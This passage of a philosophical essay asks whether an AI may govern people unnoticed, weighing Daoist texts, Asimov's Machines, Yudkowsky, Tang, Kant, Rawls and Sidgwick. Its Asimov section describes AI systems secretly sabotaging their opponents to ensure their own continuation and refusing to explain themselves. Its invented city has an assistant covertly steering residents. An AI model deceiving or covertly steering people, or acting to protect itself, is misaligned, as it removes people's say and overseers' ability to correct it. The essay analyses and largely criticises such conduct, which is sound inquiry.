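A Daoist who wanted to defend secret steering could begin with chapter 2 of the Daodejing, where sages complete their work and do not linger over it. A ruler who announced each good deed would be asking for love and praise, and in chapter 17 the ruler who is loved and praised is only second best. The Daoist could add that Zhuangzi's keeper was right to give the monkeys the offer they preferred without first explaining that both offers came to the same total.

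The Daodejing gives at least as much support to the view that the ruler leaves people alone. According to chapter 29, anyone who tries to control the world will fail, and according to chapter 48, a ruler who interferes becomes unworthy of ruling it. Neither chapter makes an exception for unnoticed interference. Steering people in secret also takes a good deal of cleverness, which is described in chapter 65 as a curse on the state.

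Much depends on what it means for a ruler to have no aims of his own. If non-action excludes only self-serving desire, he may still want things for the people. Someone who secretly slowed the traffic to save lives could then meet the standard, though an advertiser who used the same method could not. Chapter 49 suggests a stricter standard. Its sage has no fixed mind, so he presumably does not start with an idea of how people ought to live, even a kind one. No steering, secret or open, could meet that standard, because all steering is toward a chosen outcome. But the sage of chapter 3 also fails it, since he wants people to be simple and works to make them so.

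A ruler who is hard to notice may be leaving people alone or controlling them in secret. Han Fei's ruler and Laozi's sage both show no desires, but only Han Fei's ruler may be hiding some. A minister could not tell which of them he was serving, and the people, who see far less of the ruler than his ministers do, would have even less evidence.

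## Hidden adjustments and fixed rules as two ways an AI could govern

An AI could govern without attracting notice by continually adjusting people's affairs out of sight, or by changing the rules they live by and then leaving them alone. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined machines that never stop adjusting the world economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sketched a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that improves the rules and then withdraws. People might notice very little in either case, but they would have much more influence over their own lives under fixed rules than under continual adjustment.

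### Asimov's Machines

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in a world without war, famine or unemployment. Four computers called the Machines direct production, each in its own region of the Earth. They cannot force anyone to obey, but people follow their instructions because doing so works, and because the Machines are robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm.

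Then small things go wrong, such as World Steel producing 20,000 tons too much and a canal in Mexico falling two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, gives a Machine the steel data and asks it to explain the surplus. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." No engineer can check its circuits, because people used each generation of these computers to design the next, ten times over, and nobody understands the result.

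Byerley finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that this would achieve nothing, because a Machine learns how far each manager strays from its instructions and allows for it next time. To use invented numbers, if a steel director always makes a quarter more than he is told to and the right amount is 100 tons, the Machine tells him to make 80, so he makes 100 when he defies it.

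So the errors must be deliberate. Calvin thinks the Machines predict that their own destruction would do humanity more economic harm than anything else, and are therefore removing their opponents from important jobs while hurting each as little as possible. The owner of an iodine plant loses his business and takes a lesser post. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, gets the blame for a cave-in and quits. Nobody believes him when he insists that the Machine's answer was different the first time, though he was telling the truth if Calvin is right.

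Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, reads the story as a warning, because the people whose plans fail will never learn why or how to seek redress. Villafranca has nowhere to take his complaint, because the only evidence anyone will look at is the Machine's second answer, according to which he made a mistake.

People in the story know that the Machines exist and roughly what they are for, much like the people in the older reading of chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*. They do not know that some of the Machines' instructions are deliberately wrong. Calvin defends the secrecy by arguing that the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, and that they would resist changes that were good for them because people tend to think that whatever they are used to is best. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never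 had any, because climate, war and economic forces had always decided its future.

This argument has some merit, since a drought can ruin a farmer as thoroughly as the Machines ruined Villafranca. But a drought does not adapt to the farmer's response, so he can get water by digging a well. The steel director gains nothing by defying the Machine, because it has already allowed for his defiance.

Calvin is also guessing, as she more or less admits. Malfunctioning Machines might have produced the same canal delay and the same refusal to explain. Asimov does not settle the matter. As a recent Deseret News retelling points out, the story ends with Calvin calling the outcome wonderful and Byerley calling it horrible.

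### Better rules, then silence

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. When he tries to picture what a beneficial superintelligence ought to do, he imagines it improving the world's rules, then withdrawing from view, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishing once nobody needs it.

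He adds that he would not program this preference into an AI. He thinks programmers should not build in their own ideals, however attractive, and that the AI should instead work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. If humanity would want a busier guardian, that would override his own wish for a silent one.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky, replied in the comments that this was still Yudkowsky's own choice for the world. Many people would see an attempt to put them under such an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. That is a fair defence of his motives, but it does less to answer the worry about power, because an AI able to rewrite the rules for everyone would, at that moment, have more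 power than any ruler in history, even if it left the next day.

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) explains the appeal of fixed rules through the legal practice of following precedent. He used to think judges followed old decisions out of misplaced respect for the past. Then he learned the usual rationale, that people can plan their lives only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law has to be steady enough for people to improve their own lives within it, but it does not have to make the world perfect.

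Gravity is his model. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because everyone knows it applies without exception, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. If something like a god adjusted events to suit individuals, people would spend their time pleading with it. The least harmful help he can think of is therefore a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and no "meddling gods" beyond that.

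In the invented city, a fixed rule might be a roundabout at the dangerous junction. Drivers can see it, learn how it works and plan around it, and the number of deaths still depends on how they drive. The assistant could instead keep adjusting its suggestions so that yearly deaths came to exactly 30. It would steer drivers harder when they grew careless and ease off when they grew careful, so driving more carefully would save no lives.

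One commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that the rules people want could be as simple as gravity. Enforcing a rule like "Nobody dies in a road accident" would require something to watch every road and judge every case, so people would again be living under a mind that intervenes. Someone replied that people predict judges quite well, despite the complexity of what judges do, because they can think a case through in the same way. This helps only if the mind behind the rules thinks much as people do, and a superintelligence might not. Simple rules also seem to protect people less completely. A roundabout is easy to understand partly because it only lowers the risk of deaths and doesn't prevent them all.

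### The $250 gift and the $1,000,000 gift

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with money. An immensely powerful AI foresees that a person will earn $999,750 if left alone. It aims to ensure she has at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and does nothing more, and she earns the rest. She made 99.975% of the money herself, but if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given her the full million.

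Call her own earnings *e*, and suppose they are no more than $1,000,000. The AI gives her 1,000,000 − *e*, so her total is

(1,000,000 − *e*) + *e* = 1,000,000

however much or little she earns. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves her to earn what she can, which makes her total 1,000,000 + *e*. An extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to her total under the top-up and a full dollar under the outright gift. The outright gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it decides less of her life, because how much she ends up with still depends on what she does.

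The timing creates a difficulty, because once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, she could stop working, and then she would have only $250. If she earns *e* and the AI predicted *p*, her total is 1,000,000 + (*e* − *p*), so working harder raises her total only if she works harder than the AI predicted, which never happens if the AI predicts perfectly.

People disagree about whether this means that her choice makes no difference. The disagreement resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already filled, or not filled, a box with money according to what it expects you to choose. Yudkowsky sides with those who treat the choice and the prediction as linked. Someone who disagrees can say that with the $250 already in her hand, the rest is up to her. A cruder AI would avoid the puzzle by waiting until the end of the year and paying her the difference,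 so that her work clearly had no effect on her total.

Yudkowsky himself raises a harder objection. Suppose an AI wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750, foresees that she will earn $999,750, and gives her $1,000,000. She gets the same gift and the same total as from the AI that gives everyone a flat million, yet on his account this AI has interfered more with her life. So what she cares about seems to depend on how the AI reasons, even when the reasoning doesn't change what it does. A well-meaning AI could then do the right thing and still wrong her by how it reached the decision.

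His reply is that people sometimes care how a result comes about. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether he or an AI found the cure, but steering one's own life is a different kind of goal. A commenter gave what seems a better answer. What matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, and this can differ between two AIs even when they happen to give the same gift:

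| Her own earnings | Top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 outright | Aims at $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gift $1,000,000; total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000; total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,999,750; total $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | Gift $500,000; total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000; total $1,500,000 | Gift $1,499,750; total $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | Gift $250; total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000; total $1,999,750 | Gift $1,000,000; total $1,999,750 |

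This makes the objection much milder, because she is now concerned with the AI's policy rather than its private thoughts. She still could not discover the policy from her own bank balance, since the last row looks the same under the flat gift and the $1,999,750 target. A large group of people with different earnings could discover it by comparing their totals, if they knew there was something to compare.

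### Whether people did it themselves

In a popular though free translation, chapter 17 of the *Daodejing* ends with the people saying "we did it ourselves". People who say this usually mean that the thing would not have happened without them. Under the outright gift, the woman can truthfully say this of the second $999,750, though not of the first million. Under the top-up, she earned a larger share of the money, nearly all of it rather than half, but she would have had her million anyway.

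Asimov's character Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, makes a remark very like the people's. He calls the Machine a labour-saving device and says his people could manage without it, only more slowly. He means it, and he has good reason to be proud of what they have built. But if Calvin is right, the Machine has just removed the engineer in charge of his canal, and Ngoma has blamed the trouble on human error.

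A more literal translation has the people say that things happened of themselves. Fixed rules fit this better than hidden adjustments do. An AI that improved the rules and left might be helping things as the sage of chapter 64 does, without making them what they are. But it would have to leave the outcome open. An AI with perfect foresight would know the result of every possible set of rules and could choose the set that produced the result it wanted, as the AI aiming at $1,999,750 chose its gift. It would then have decided everything, even if it left completely afterward.

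### How much an AI has to predict

Assuming that an AI has perfect foresight may be too generous. *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) draws on the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi* to argue that people and the world are far less predictable and controllable than AI's promoters hope. D'Ambrosio acknowledges that the *Daodejing* also makes predictions. In chapter 57, for example, the people prosper once the ruler stops interfering, but the ruler does not decide in advance what their prosperity will look like. D'Ambrosio also admits that Han Fei and others found a strategy for rulers in the same book, but he sets that reading aside. This is a significant omission because Han Fei's ruler also appears to do nothing, yet has very definite results in mind.

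D'Ambrosio also points out that an algorithm is part of what it predicts, which is more troubling for benevolent steering. When Netflix recommends the film *Emma*, it is predicting that a viewer will play the film if Netflix shows it to her, not that she would have found it without help. He cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne on a similar loop in policing, where software trained on old records sends officers to certain areas, the officers find crime there, and their reports go into the next set of records.

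The same could happen in the city, where the assistant lists the longer route first. Most drivers take it, and the data then show that drivers choose it. The operator could sincerely offer this as proof that residents want the longer route. A ruler who tried to follow chapter 49 and take the people's mind as his own would have the same problem, because his own steering would have shaped some of what he found there.

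Control is still possible. An algorithm can steer people if it correctly predicts what they will do after seeing its suggestion, even if it is wrong about what they would have done by themselves. Some control needs hardly any prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, and the AI that pays the difference at the end of the year doesn't need to predict what anyone will earn. Fixed rules may require more foresight, because whoever writes them has to anticipate how people will use them for years to come. So the Daoist case for humility is a good one, but it may be a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's rule-maker than to Asimov's Machines, which can correct their mistakes as they go.

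The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an AI that starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns them from human behaviour. D'Ambrosio's practical suggestion is that the AI should stay uncertain. In the city, an assistant that never treated drivers' choices as conclusive evidence of what they wanted would have a reason to keep checking.

### Help that people rely on

Yudkowsky worries that help from a much stronger helper may cut the link between what people do and what happens to them, as the top-up does. He also worries that people may come to rely on the help so much that they stop making an effort, like children who grow up with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund and never become strong. These children could still do a great deal, but they don't need to. The outright gift may have the same effect. Every dollar the woman earns still adds to what she has, but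 with a million already in the bank, she may not bother. His example assumes that she works just as hard.

Since the loss of effort depends on what people believe, a helper might prevent it by falsely telling them that no help is coming. The operator of the city's assistant could similarly argue against telling drivers that it protects them, because they might take less care if they knew.

Yudkowsky remarks that this trick did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two former heads of the US central bank, though a superintelligence might be a better liar. His main reply is that people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe they do. Similarly, someone in love wants a partner who has feelings, not a puppet that convincingly fakes them.

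A person who cared more about being safe than about being in control would not find Yudkowsky's reply very persuasive. But when the lie hides a top-up, it also makes the woman's effort pointless. She would keep working hard all year, believing that she needed the money, for a million dollars she would have had anyway.

### Tang's local spirits

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has a similar worry about whole societies. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at the AI company DeepMind, Tang said that our "civic muscle" wastes away if AI makes all our decisions, even good ones. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *AI and Democracy* (2025), Tang compared this to sending a robot to the gym to lift weights for you, which makes you no stronger however much the robot lifts.

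In the DeepMind talk, Tang warned that an AI thousands of times faster than people could become the gardener and make humanity the garden. Tang rejects both human and AI gardeners because the role lets one side define the rules. The objection applies to Yudkowsky's silent superintelligence as well as to Asimov's Machines, although Yudkowsky's would at least stop intervening.

Tang favours many small AI systems modelled on *kami*, the spirits of particular places in Japan's Shinto tradition. The guardian of a river looks after the river and does not try to manage the forest. Engineers would have to build in such limits through caps on resources, expiry dates and agreements not to expand. A system could take on new tasks only with fresh democratic approval.

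Tang also connects Daoism with open government. Tang first learned about anarchism from the stories of Laozi and Zhuangzi, and explained the Daoist approach to Cockerell (2021), in *Audrey Tang*, as "to do without doing". For a minister, this meant making room for citizens to try ideas without waiting for officials, but the minister could still act openly. In the same interview, Tang described a boy who rang the government's Covid hotline because he had been given pink masks and did not want to wear one to school. At the next press conference, all the officials wore pink on national television, plainly trying to change what schoolchildren thought of pink masks.

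Another Covid story resembles the end of chapter 17, where the people say they did it themselves. People had found a way to reuse masks by heating them in rice cookers, and the health minister heated one in front of the nation. Tang told archive.tw (2020) that people would then understand that "it's their idea, their innovation". Here the people could truthfully say they had done it themselves, and the government had helped by telling everyone the idea was theirs. Tang also likes to quote chapter 17 on trust, "to give no trust is to get no trust", and takes it to mean that a government has to trust people with information before it can expect them to trust it.

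In *The Dao of Crisis*, Klein discusses another image Tang borrowed from the *Daodejing*, the clay pot of chapter 11, which is useful because it is hollow. Tang claimed only to have hollowed out the clay. Klein suggests that the *Daodejing* may look anarchist or paternalist depending on whether the reader focuses on the empty space or the clay that shapes it.

In 2015, Taiwan used a program called Polis to settle a dispute over the taxi company Uber. Participants could agree or disagree with one another's statements but could not reply to them, and the program rewarded statements that appealed to opposing groups. These rules steered the discussion away from quarrels and towards common ground, but they were the same for everyone, and people could see how they worked. What went into the eventual law also depended on what participants wrote. Tang reports that trust in the government rose from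 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020 and gives such methods part of the credit. It is hard to know how much they contributed, because Taiwan also changed presidents during that period and handled the start of the pandemic well.

Several commenters on the DeepMind talk doubted that small, limited AIs could last. They argued that an AI without limits could gather more resources and overpower the limited ones, much as the most ambitious people tend to end up with the most influence. Tang answered that this holds where attack is easier than defence, and that societies should work to make defence easier. The plan would succeed under that condition, but Tang's answer does not show that anyone can bring it about.

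Somebody has to enforce the expiry dates, and Tang gives that job to the public, who would have to approve any wider role for a local AI. People cannot approve or reject something they have never heard of, so they would have to know about Tang's AIs, even if those AIs worked quietly.

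## The demand that the principles of rule be public

Immanuel Kant thought that if a ruler has to hide a policy for it to succeed, the policy is unjust. He argued this in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states might end war for good. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), connects Kant's view with the Enlightenment's faith that ordinary citizens can judge politics for themselves. Plato and Machiavelli, by contrast, had thought that governments needed to lie.

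### Kant's two formulas

Kant's formulas apply to maxims, the general principles on which people act. "Search travellers at random" is a maxim, and searching a particular traveller is an action that falls under it.

Kant's negative formula holds that actions bearing on other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). The test is whether a policy would defeat itself if it were announced to everyone. Kant's example is a large state that wants to annex a small one because the small one divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would band together and rival powers would fight over the small state. Kant takes the need for secrecy as a sign of injustice, arguing that a plan is bound to turn everyone against it only if it threatens everyone with injustice.

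This step is doubtful, because plans can fail when announced for reasons other than injustice. In the encyclopedia's example, police plan to raid a local mafia on a certain day. The mafiosi would hide if the police published the date, but that does not make the raid unjust. Luban suggests that such a failure counts against a policy only if its cause is at least partly morally justifiable. Small states' resistance to conquest meets this condition, but mafiosi hiding from the police does not.

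As Kant himself says, passing the test does not make a policy right either, because someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. A head of state whom nobody can resist may openly promise to execute the leaders of any rebellion, and the announcement will not hinder him. So the stronger a despot is, the more of his policies will pass the test.

Kant's less well-known affirmative formula says that maxims that need publicity in order to achieve their end "agree with politics and right combined". He reasons that a policy which works only if the public knows about it must depend on the public's trust, and must therefore serve its happiness and respect its rights. This seems too generous, since a tyrant who tries to frighten people into obedience also needs them to hear his threats. In any case, the formula applies only to maxims that need publicity, so it neither supports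 nor condemns unnoticed steering, which by its nature does not need it.

Kant's negative test is also hypothetical. It asks what would happen if people knew, and a policy could pass although nobody ever told them.

### Rawls and what citizens should know

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens actually to know how their society works. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes three levels of publicity:

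- Citizens know and accept the principles of justice that govern their main institutions, know that others accept them too, and can see that the institutions satisfy them.
- They share the general beliefs about human nature and society that support those principles, and they can reach these beliefs by ordinary methods of inquiry.
- The full justification of the principles is available to anyone who wants to study it, though many people won't.

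Rawls had the basic structure of a society in mind, but the levels are easy to apply to the invented city. At the first level, residents would know that the assistant trades travel time for safety, and that their neighbours knew it too. At the second, they would have the accident figures and the evidence that people tend to choose whatever is at the top of a list. At the third, they could read the argument that a small reduction in risk is worth two minutes.

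One of Rawls's reasons is that institutions shape people's characters and aims, and he thinks free people should be in a position to know about these influences and accept them. A resident in version 1, where the operator tells nobody, might come to think of herself as someone who likes quiet roads, without knowing that she takes them because the assistant lists them first.

Rawls also wanted a society to be stable without depending on illusions. People may obey a king because they think he is a god, but their obedience lasts only as long as the belief does. Rawls hoped that citizens would support just institutions because they could see that the institutions were just. A defender of version 1 could reply that the city is stable, since nobody objects to steering they have never heard of. But that stability lasts only until somebody leaks the policy. Even residents who would have welcomed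 the steering may then feel that the operator has made fools of them.

Another reason to make the principles public is that citizens should be able to justify their arrangements to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares citizens who cannot tell whether others are doing their part to members of an orchestra who cannot hear one another play. In version 1, a driver loses two minutes so that a cyclist gets home alive. Neither knows they are cooperating, so the driver cannot take pride in helping and the cyclist cannot ask whether the burden is fair.

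The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can require things nobody is able to check. A husband who says his back hurts too much to wash up may or may not be doing his fair share of the housework, and even he may not be sure, but justice clearly still applies to housework. Rawls's defenders can answer that publicity matters most when a principle demands a lot of people, though that would make two minutes in a car a poor case for insisting on it. But the husband in Cohen's example knows the principle he is supposed to follow. The example shows that people can follow a public principle without being able to measure how well they follow it, and it doesn't support hiding the principle from them.

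### Acts that are right only in secret

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick came close to reversing Kant's test. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do secretly "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

He compares lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everyone lied, and also if everyone were celibate. A society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will want to marry anyway. It can't so safely announce that people may lie when lying does good, because their dislike of lying would fade and they would lie far too often. So a useful lie may be right only while such lies are rare and few people know that they can be right. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, which Luban calls "conspiratorial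 utilitarianism". (Sidgwick did publish it, in a book of some 500 pages.)

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that knows the true principles and manages a population that does not know them. Like Rawls, he hoped for a society whose ethical practices do not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work.

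A follower of Sidgwick could answer that colonial governors were less wise and kind than they believed, and that a truly wise and impartial elite would be different. But the governors thought they were such an elite, and the people they ruled had little power to correct them. Luban adds that even though both the wise and leaders are few, the leaders aren't necessarily the wise.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that his conclusion follows from consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. The standard illustration is a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. If people found out, they would stop going to hospital, and many more would die. If nobody ever found out, more people would live. A consequentialist who wants to call the killing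 wrong even if it stayed secret has to find some other bad consequence or give up consequentialism.

Many people will take this as a reason to give it up. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that our horror at the surgeon is useful, because such killings nearly always do harm, but doesn't prove that every one of them is wrong. They favour transparency in most circumstances, as Brad Hooker acknowledges in *Publicity in morality*, where he disagrees with them. Hooker judges acts by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them, so his rules have to be suitable for everyone to know.

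Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defends an objection that applies to steering. A moral theory distributes benefits and burdens, and people have special knowledge of what a burden means to them. If the theory has to be hidden from some of them, they cannot say whether their burdens are justified. A two-minute delay may not matter to most drivers, but it may matter a great deal to a nurse whose manager has already warned her about lateness. The assistant doesn't know about the warning, and in version 1 she has no reason to mention it.

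Defending secrecy also makes the defender harder to trust. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer came to recommend giving about 10% of one's income because his real, much stricter view put people off. This may be unfair, since Singer has openly discussed the worry that people ignore a morality that demands too much. But someone who has argued for useful concealment can't easily clear himself by denying that he is concealing anything. An AI whose developer endorsed Sidgwick's view would have the same problem whenever it told people it was not steering them.

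Sidgwick's argument is weaker when the agent is an AI, because it depends on the secret exceptions being rare. Sidgwick conceded that it would fail in a community entirely of enlightened utilitarians. None of them could excuse a lie as an exception, because each would have to expect others in the same position to reason the same way and lie too. Copies of one AI system face much the same problem. If the assistant in one city concludes that it may deceive residents for their own good, copies in a thousand other cities, given similar evidence, will probably conclude the same.

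### Secret in its particulars

Governments need some secrets. Police who had to mark every patrol car would catch few speeding drivers. But they can announce that some of their cars are unmarked, and those cars will still work. They may even work better, since drivers will suspect that any ordinary car could be a police car. Luban similarly argues that the details of a policy may be secret if the policy of keeping them secret can itself be defended openly.

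The political theorist Dennis Thompson has a similar principle, which *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Thompson also holds that the secrecy must be necessary. (Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudges popular, ask governments to avoid policies they could not defend in public.)

It is hard to decide how general the public statement may be. Officials who announce that they will raid the docks on Tuesday defeat the purpose of the raid, but they can safely announce that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. Almost any policy can meet the demand for publicity if officials state it vaguely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical courts whose real aim is peace, and which keep the peace best when people believe that their aim is justice. Announcing this would undermine that belief,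 but the courts could safely announce that an institution may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal while letting people think it is pursuing another.

A vague statement can mislead even people who are paying close attention. *Secret Law* (2018) describes the case of section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to an investigation. Americans could read the section and knew that a secret court was interpreting it. Civil liberties groups worried that the FBI would look at people's library records and campaigned about that for years. Meanwhile, the court had interpreted the section to let the National Security Agency collect records of all domestic telephone calls. The public learned this only when Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013.

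If the operator in version 2 published only "we sometimes adjust suggestions for your safety", residents might argue about routes and never think to ask about the news. A better statement would list the kinds of suggestion the assistant reorders, the purpose of reordering them, and roughly what residents lose as a result. It could leave out which suggestion the assistant moved tonight. A useful test is whether a resident who would object to the policy could tell that from reading the statement.

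In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) distinguishes shallow secrets, where outsiders know that somebody is withholding something, from deep secrets, where they have no idea that there is anything to know. In version 2, the reason for tonight's route is a shallow secret, and a resident can ask about it. In version 1, the whole scheme is a deep secret, so nothing prompts her to ask.

Pozen thinks deep secrets can occasionally do good. Suppose a public health agency discovers an unfamiliar virus and says nothing while it investigates, to avoid a panic. Silence may look like the right decision if the virus proves harmless, but the agency has decided for everyone that avoiding a possible panic matters more than people's chance to take their own precautions, and its expertise in viruses gives it no special skill in weighing the two. An AI might likewise know far more than any resident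 about which junctions are dangerous without knowing any more than she does about how she should spend her evening.

Deep secrets also mislead people about why things happen. Where there is a hidden plan, Pozen writes, they "will see only chance and circumstance". In chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*, the people say that things happened by themselves. If their ruler had secretly arranged those things, they would be making this mistake.

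### The argument against unnoticed AI rule

The case from publicity against unnoticed AI rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that steers a whole population exercises power over it.
2. Power over a population is legitimate only if the people can know the principles that guide it.
3. When an AI rules unnoticed, people cannot know those principles.
4. Therefore, unnoticed AI rule is not legitimate.

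The first premise is equally true in all three versions of the city, because the assistant does the same things in each. Moving one driver's route up a list exercises very little power, but the same policy determines which junctions a million people cross and which reports they read first.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Kant's test supports only a weaker claim, that the principles must be able to survive an announcement. If the steering would reduce deaths just as much when residents know about it, version 1 passes even though it is unannounced, because announcing the policy would not defeat it. This is an odd defence, because if openness would cause no extra deaths, road safety gives the operator no reason to keep quiet. Version 1 fails Rawls's stronger requirement whatever effect an announcement would have. Version 2 can meet that requirement if its statement is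 specific enough. So can version 3, though marking each steered suggestion would not by itself tell residents why the operator thinks the policy is justified.

Suppose instead that the steering would fail if the operator published the policy, with deaths rising back to 40. On Luban's view, the reason for the failure matters. Drivers might ignore the assistant because they think they should decide how to use their own time, which is a reasonable objection and counts against the policy. Or they might feel protected and drive carelessly. In that case, the policy would fail without anyone having a complaint against it, much as the raid fails when the mafiosi read the date.

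The operator can't easily tell these apart. As Pozen points out, an official who believes the public would accept a deep secret cannot properly test that belief without making the secret shallower. The operator could publish the policy in one city, keep it secret in another, compare the deaths, and listen to the complaints. If deaths stayed low in the first city, the operator would lose its best excuse for secrecy in the second.

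Announcing the policy might also weaken it without defeating it. Suppose a secret policy would cut yearly deaths from 40 to 30, and a public one would cut them only to 34. (How much disclosure really weakens influence is a matter for experiments.) The public policy still saves six lives a year, so it has not defeated itself, but four more people die each year than under the secret one. A follower of Sidgwick would keep the policy secret, provided the secret was unlikely to come out. Anyone who accepts the second premise has to accept those four deaths, or else treat road safety as an exception and explain why the operator may decide by itself when to make one.

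A practical reason to be wary of such exceptions is that people who keep their rules secret are not good at admitting mistakes. *Secret Law* describes a Stanford graduate student whom the US government put on its No-Fly List because an FBI agent had misunderstood a form. The government fought her in court, and the error came to light only at a trial eight years after she sued. She knew something had gone wrong when she could not board a plane, but a resident whom the city's assistant mistakenly steered down a more dangerous road would not know that anything had gone wrong.

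The third premise is true of version 1 but false of version 2, where residents can know the principles even if they do not notice the steering in each case. So the argument does not count against all unobtrusive steering. A Daoist who wants a ruler to govern without fuss could accept its conclusion, since the ruler would only have to let people find out how he governs.

Even this may be hard for an AI, because the published policy has to be the one the assistant actually follows. If the operator trained the assistant to reduce deaths and it worked out its own way of doing so, the operator may know little beyond the aim. Nobody in Asimov's story could have published the Machines' principles, because nobody understood the Machines. If the operator released the results, residents could still check some of them, such as the number of deaths, the average delay, and how often the night bus came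 first. This would be like checking whether people obey a littering rule by looking at how clean the streets are.

The operator could also publish the real rule but give a false reason for it, for example by saying that the longer route is there to ease congestion. Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* discusses a form of publicity that forbids officials from hiding the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. Rawls's third level would also rule out a false reason, since residents could not examine the real justification.

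Even complete honesty would not make the AI's rule legitimate. An AI that nobody could resist would be in the position of Kant's head of state. It could publish all its rules and reasons and keep acting on them whatever people thought.

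## Whether people can consent to steering they do not perceive

People's consent would give an AI permission to steer them, which publishing its rules does not. To consent is to knowingly allow something that would otherwise be wrong, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her open. People who never notice the steering seem unable to consent to it. But people often agree to something without agreeing to each instance of it, so a defender of unnoticed steering could look for consent in how people live, what they would have said if asked, what they say later, or a policy they accepted beforehand.

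### What consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medical ethicists count consent as valid when the person is capable of deciding, has enough information and decides voluntarily. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a competent adult who agrees freely has still not given valid consent unless she understands what she is authorising. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, explains that agreement obtained through coercion, undue influence or exploitation is not voluntary. He adds that some voluntary agreements do not bind, such as an agreement to become a slave.

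Nobody can meet these conditions for a single act of unnoticed steering. Suppose the assistant in the invented city asks a resident on Friday night whether it may list the night bus first, so that she is less likely to drive. If she understands the question, she has noticed the steering. If the question is so vague that she doesn't notice, she doesn't know what she is permitting. If the assistant never asks, she has no chance to refuse. If it asks on Monday instead, she will still notice the steering on Friday unless she has forgotten the question.

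### Staying put

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can tacitly consent to a government by using its territory, even if they only travel on its highways. By that standard, every driver who asks a city's AI assistant for a route has consented to the assistant's influence on their choices.

The philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying somewhere can express consent only if a person believes he can choose whether to stay. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country. Saying that he consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown.

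The man on the ship will at least see the captain when he wakes, whereas residents in version 1, where the operator tells nobody, may never find out that they are being steered. Version 2 has a published policy, so someone who reads it before installing the assistant can come closer to what Hume called the truest tacit consent, that of a foreigner who learns about a country's ruler and laws before he settles there. But if the city's buses, clinics and schools all work through the assistant, she could lose much more than two minutes a trip by giving it up, and her continued use would then be no better evidence of consent than the man's staying on the ship.

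Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that hardly any government had ever had it, so legitimate government must have some other foundation too. A defender of unnoticed steering could reasonably ask why an AI should need consent when states do without it. Hume's answer for states was that people cannot live together securely without government. The city's steering is hard to justify that way. Without it, ten more people a year would die, which is a serious loss, but the city would still function.

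### What people would have agreed to

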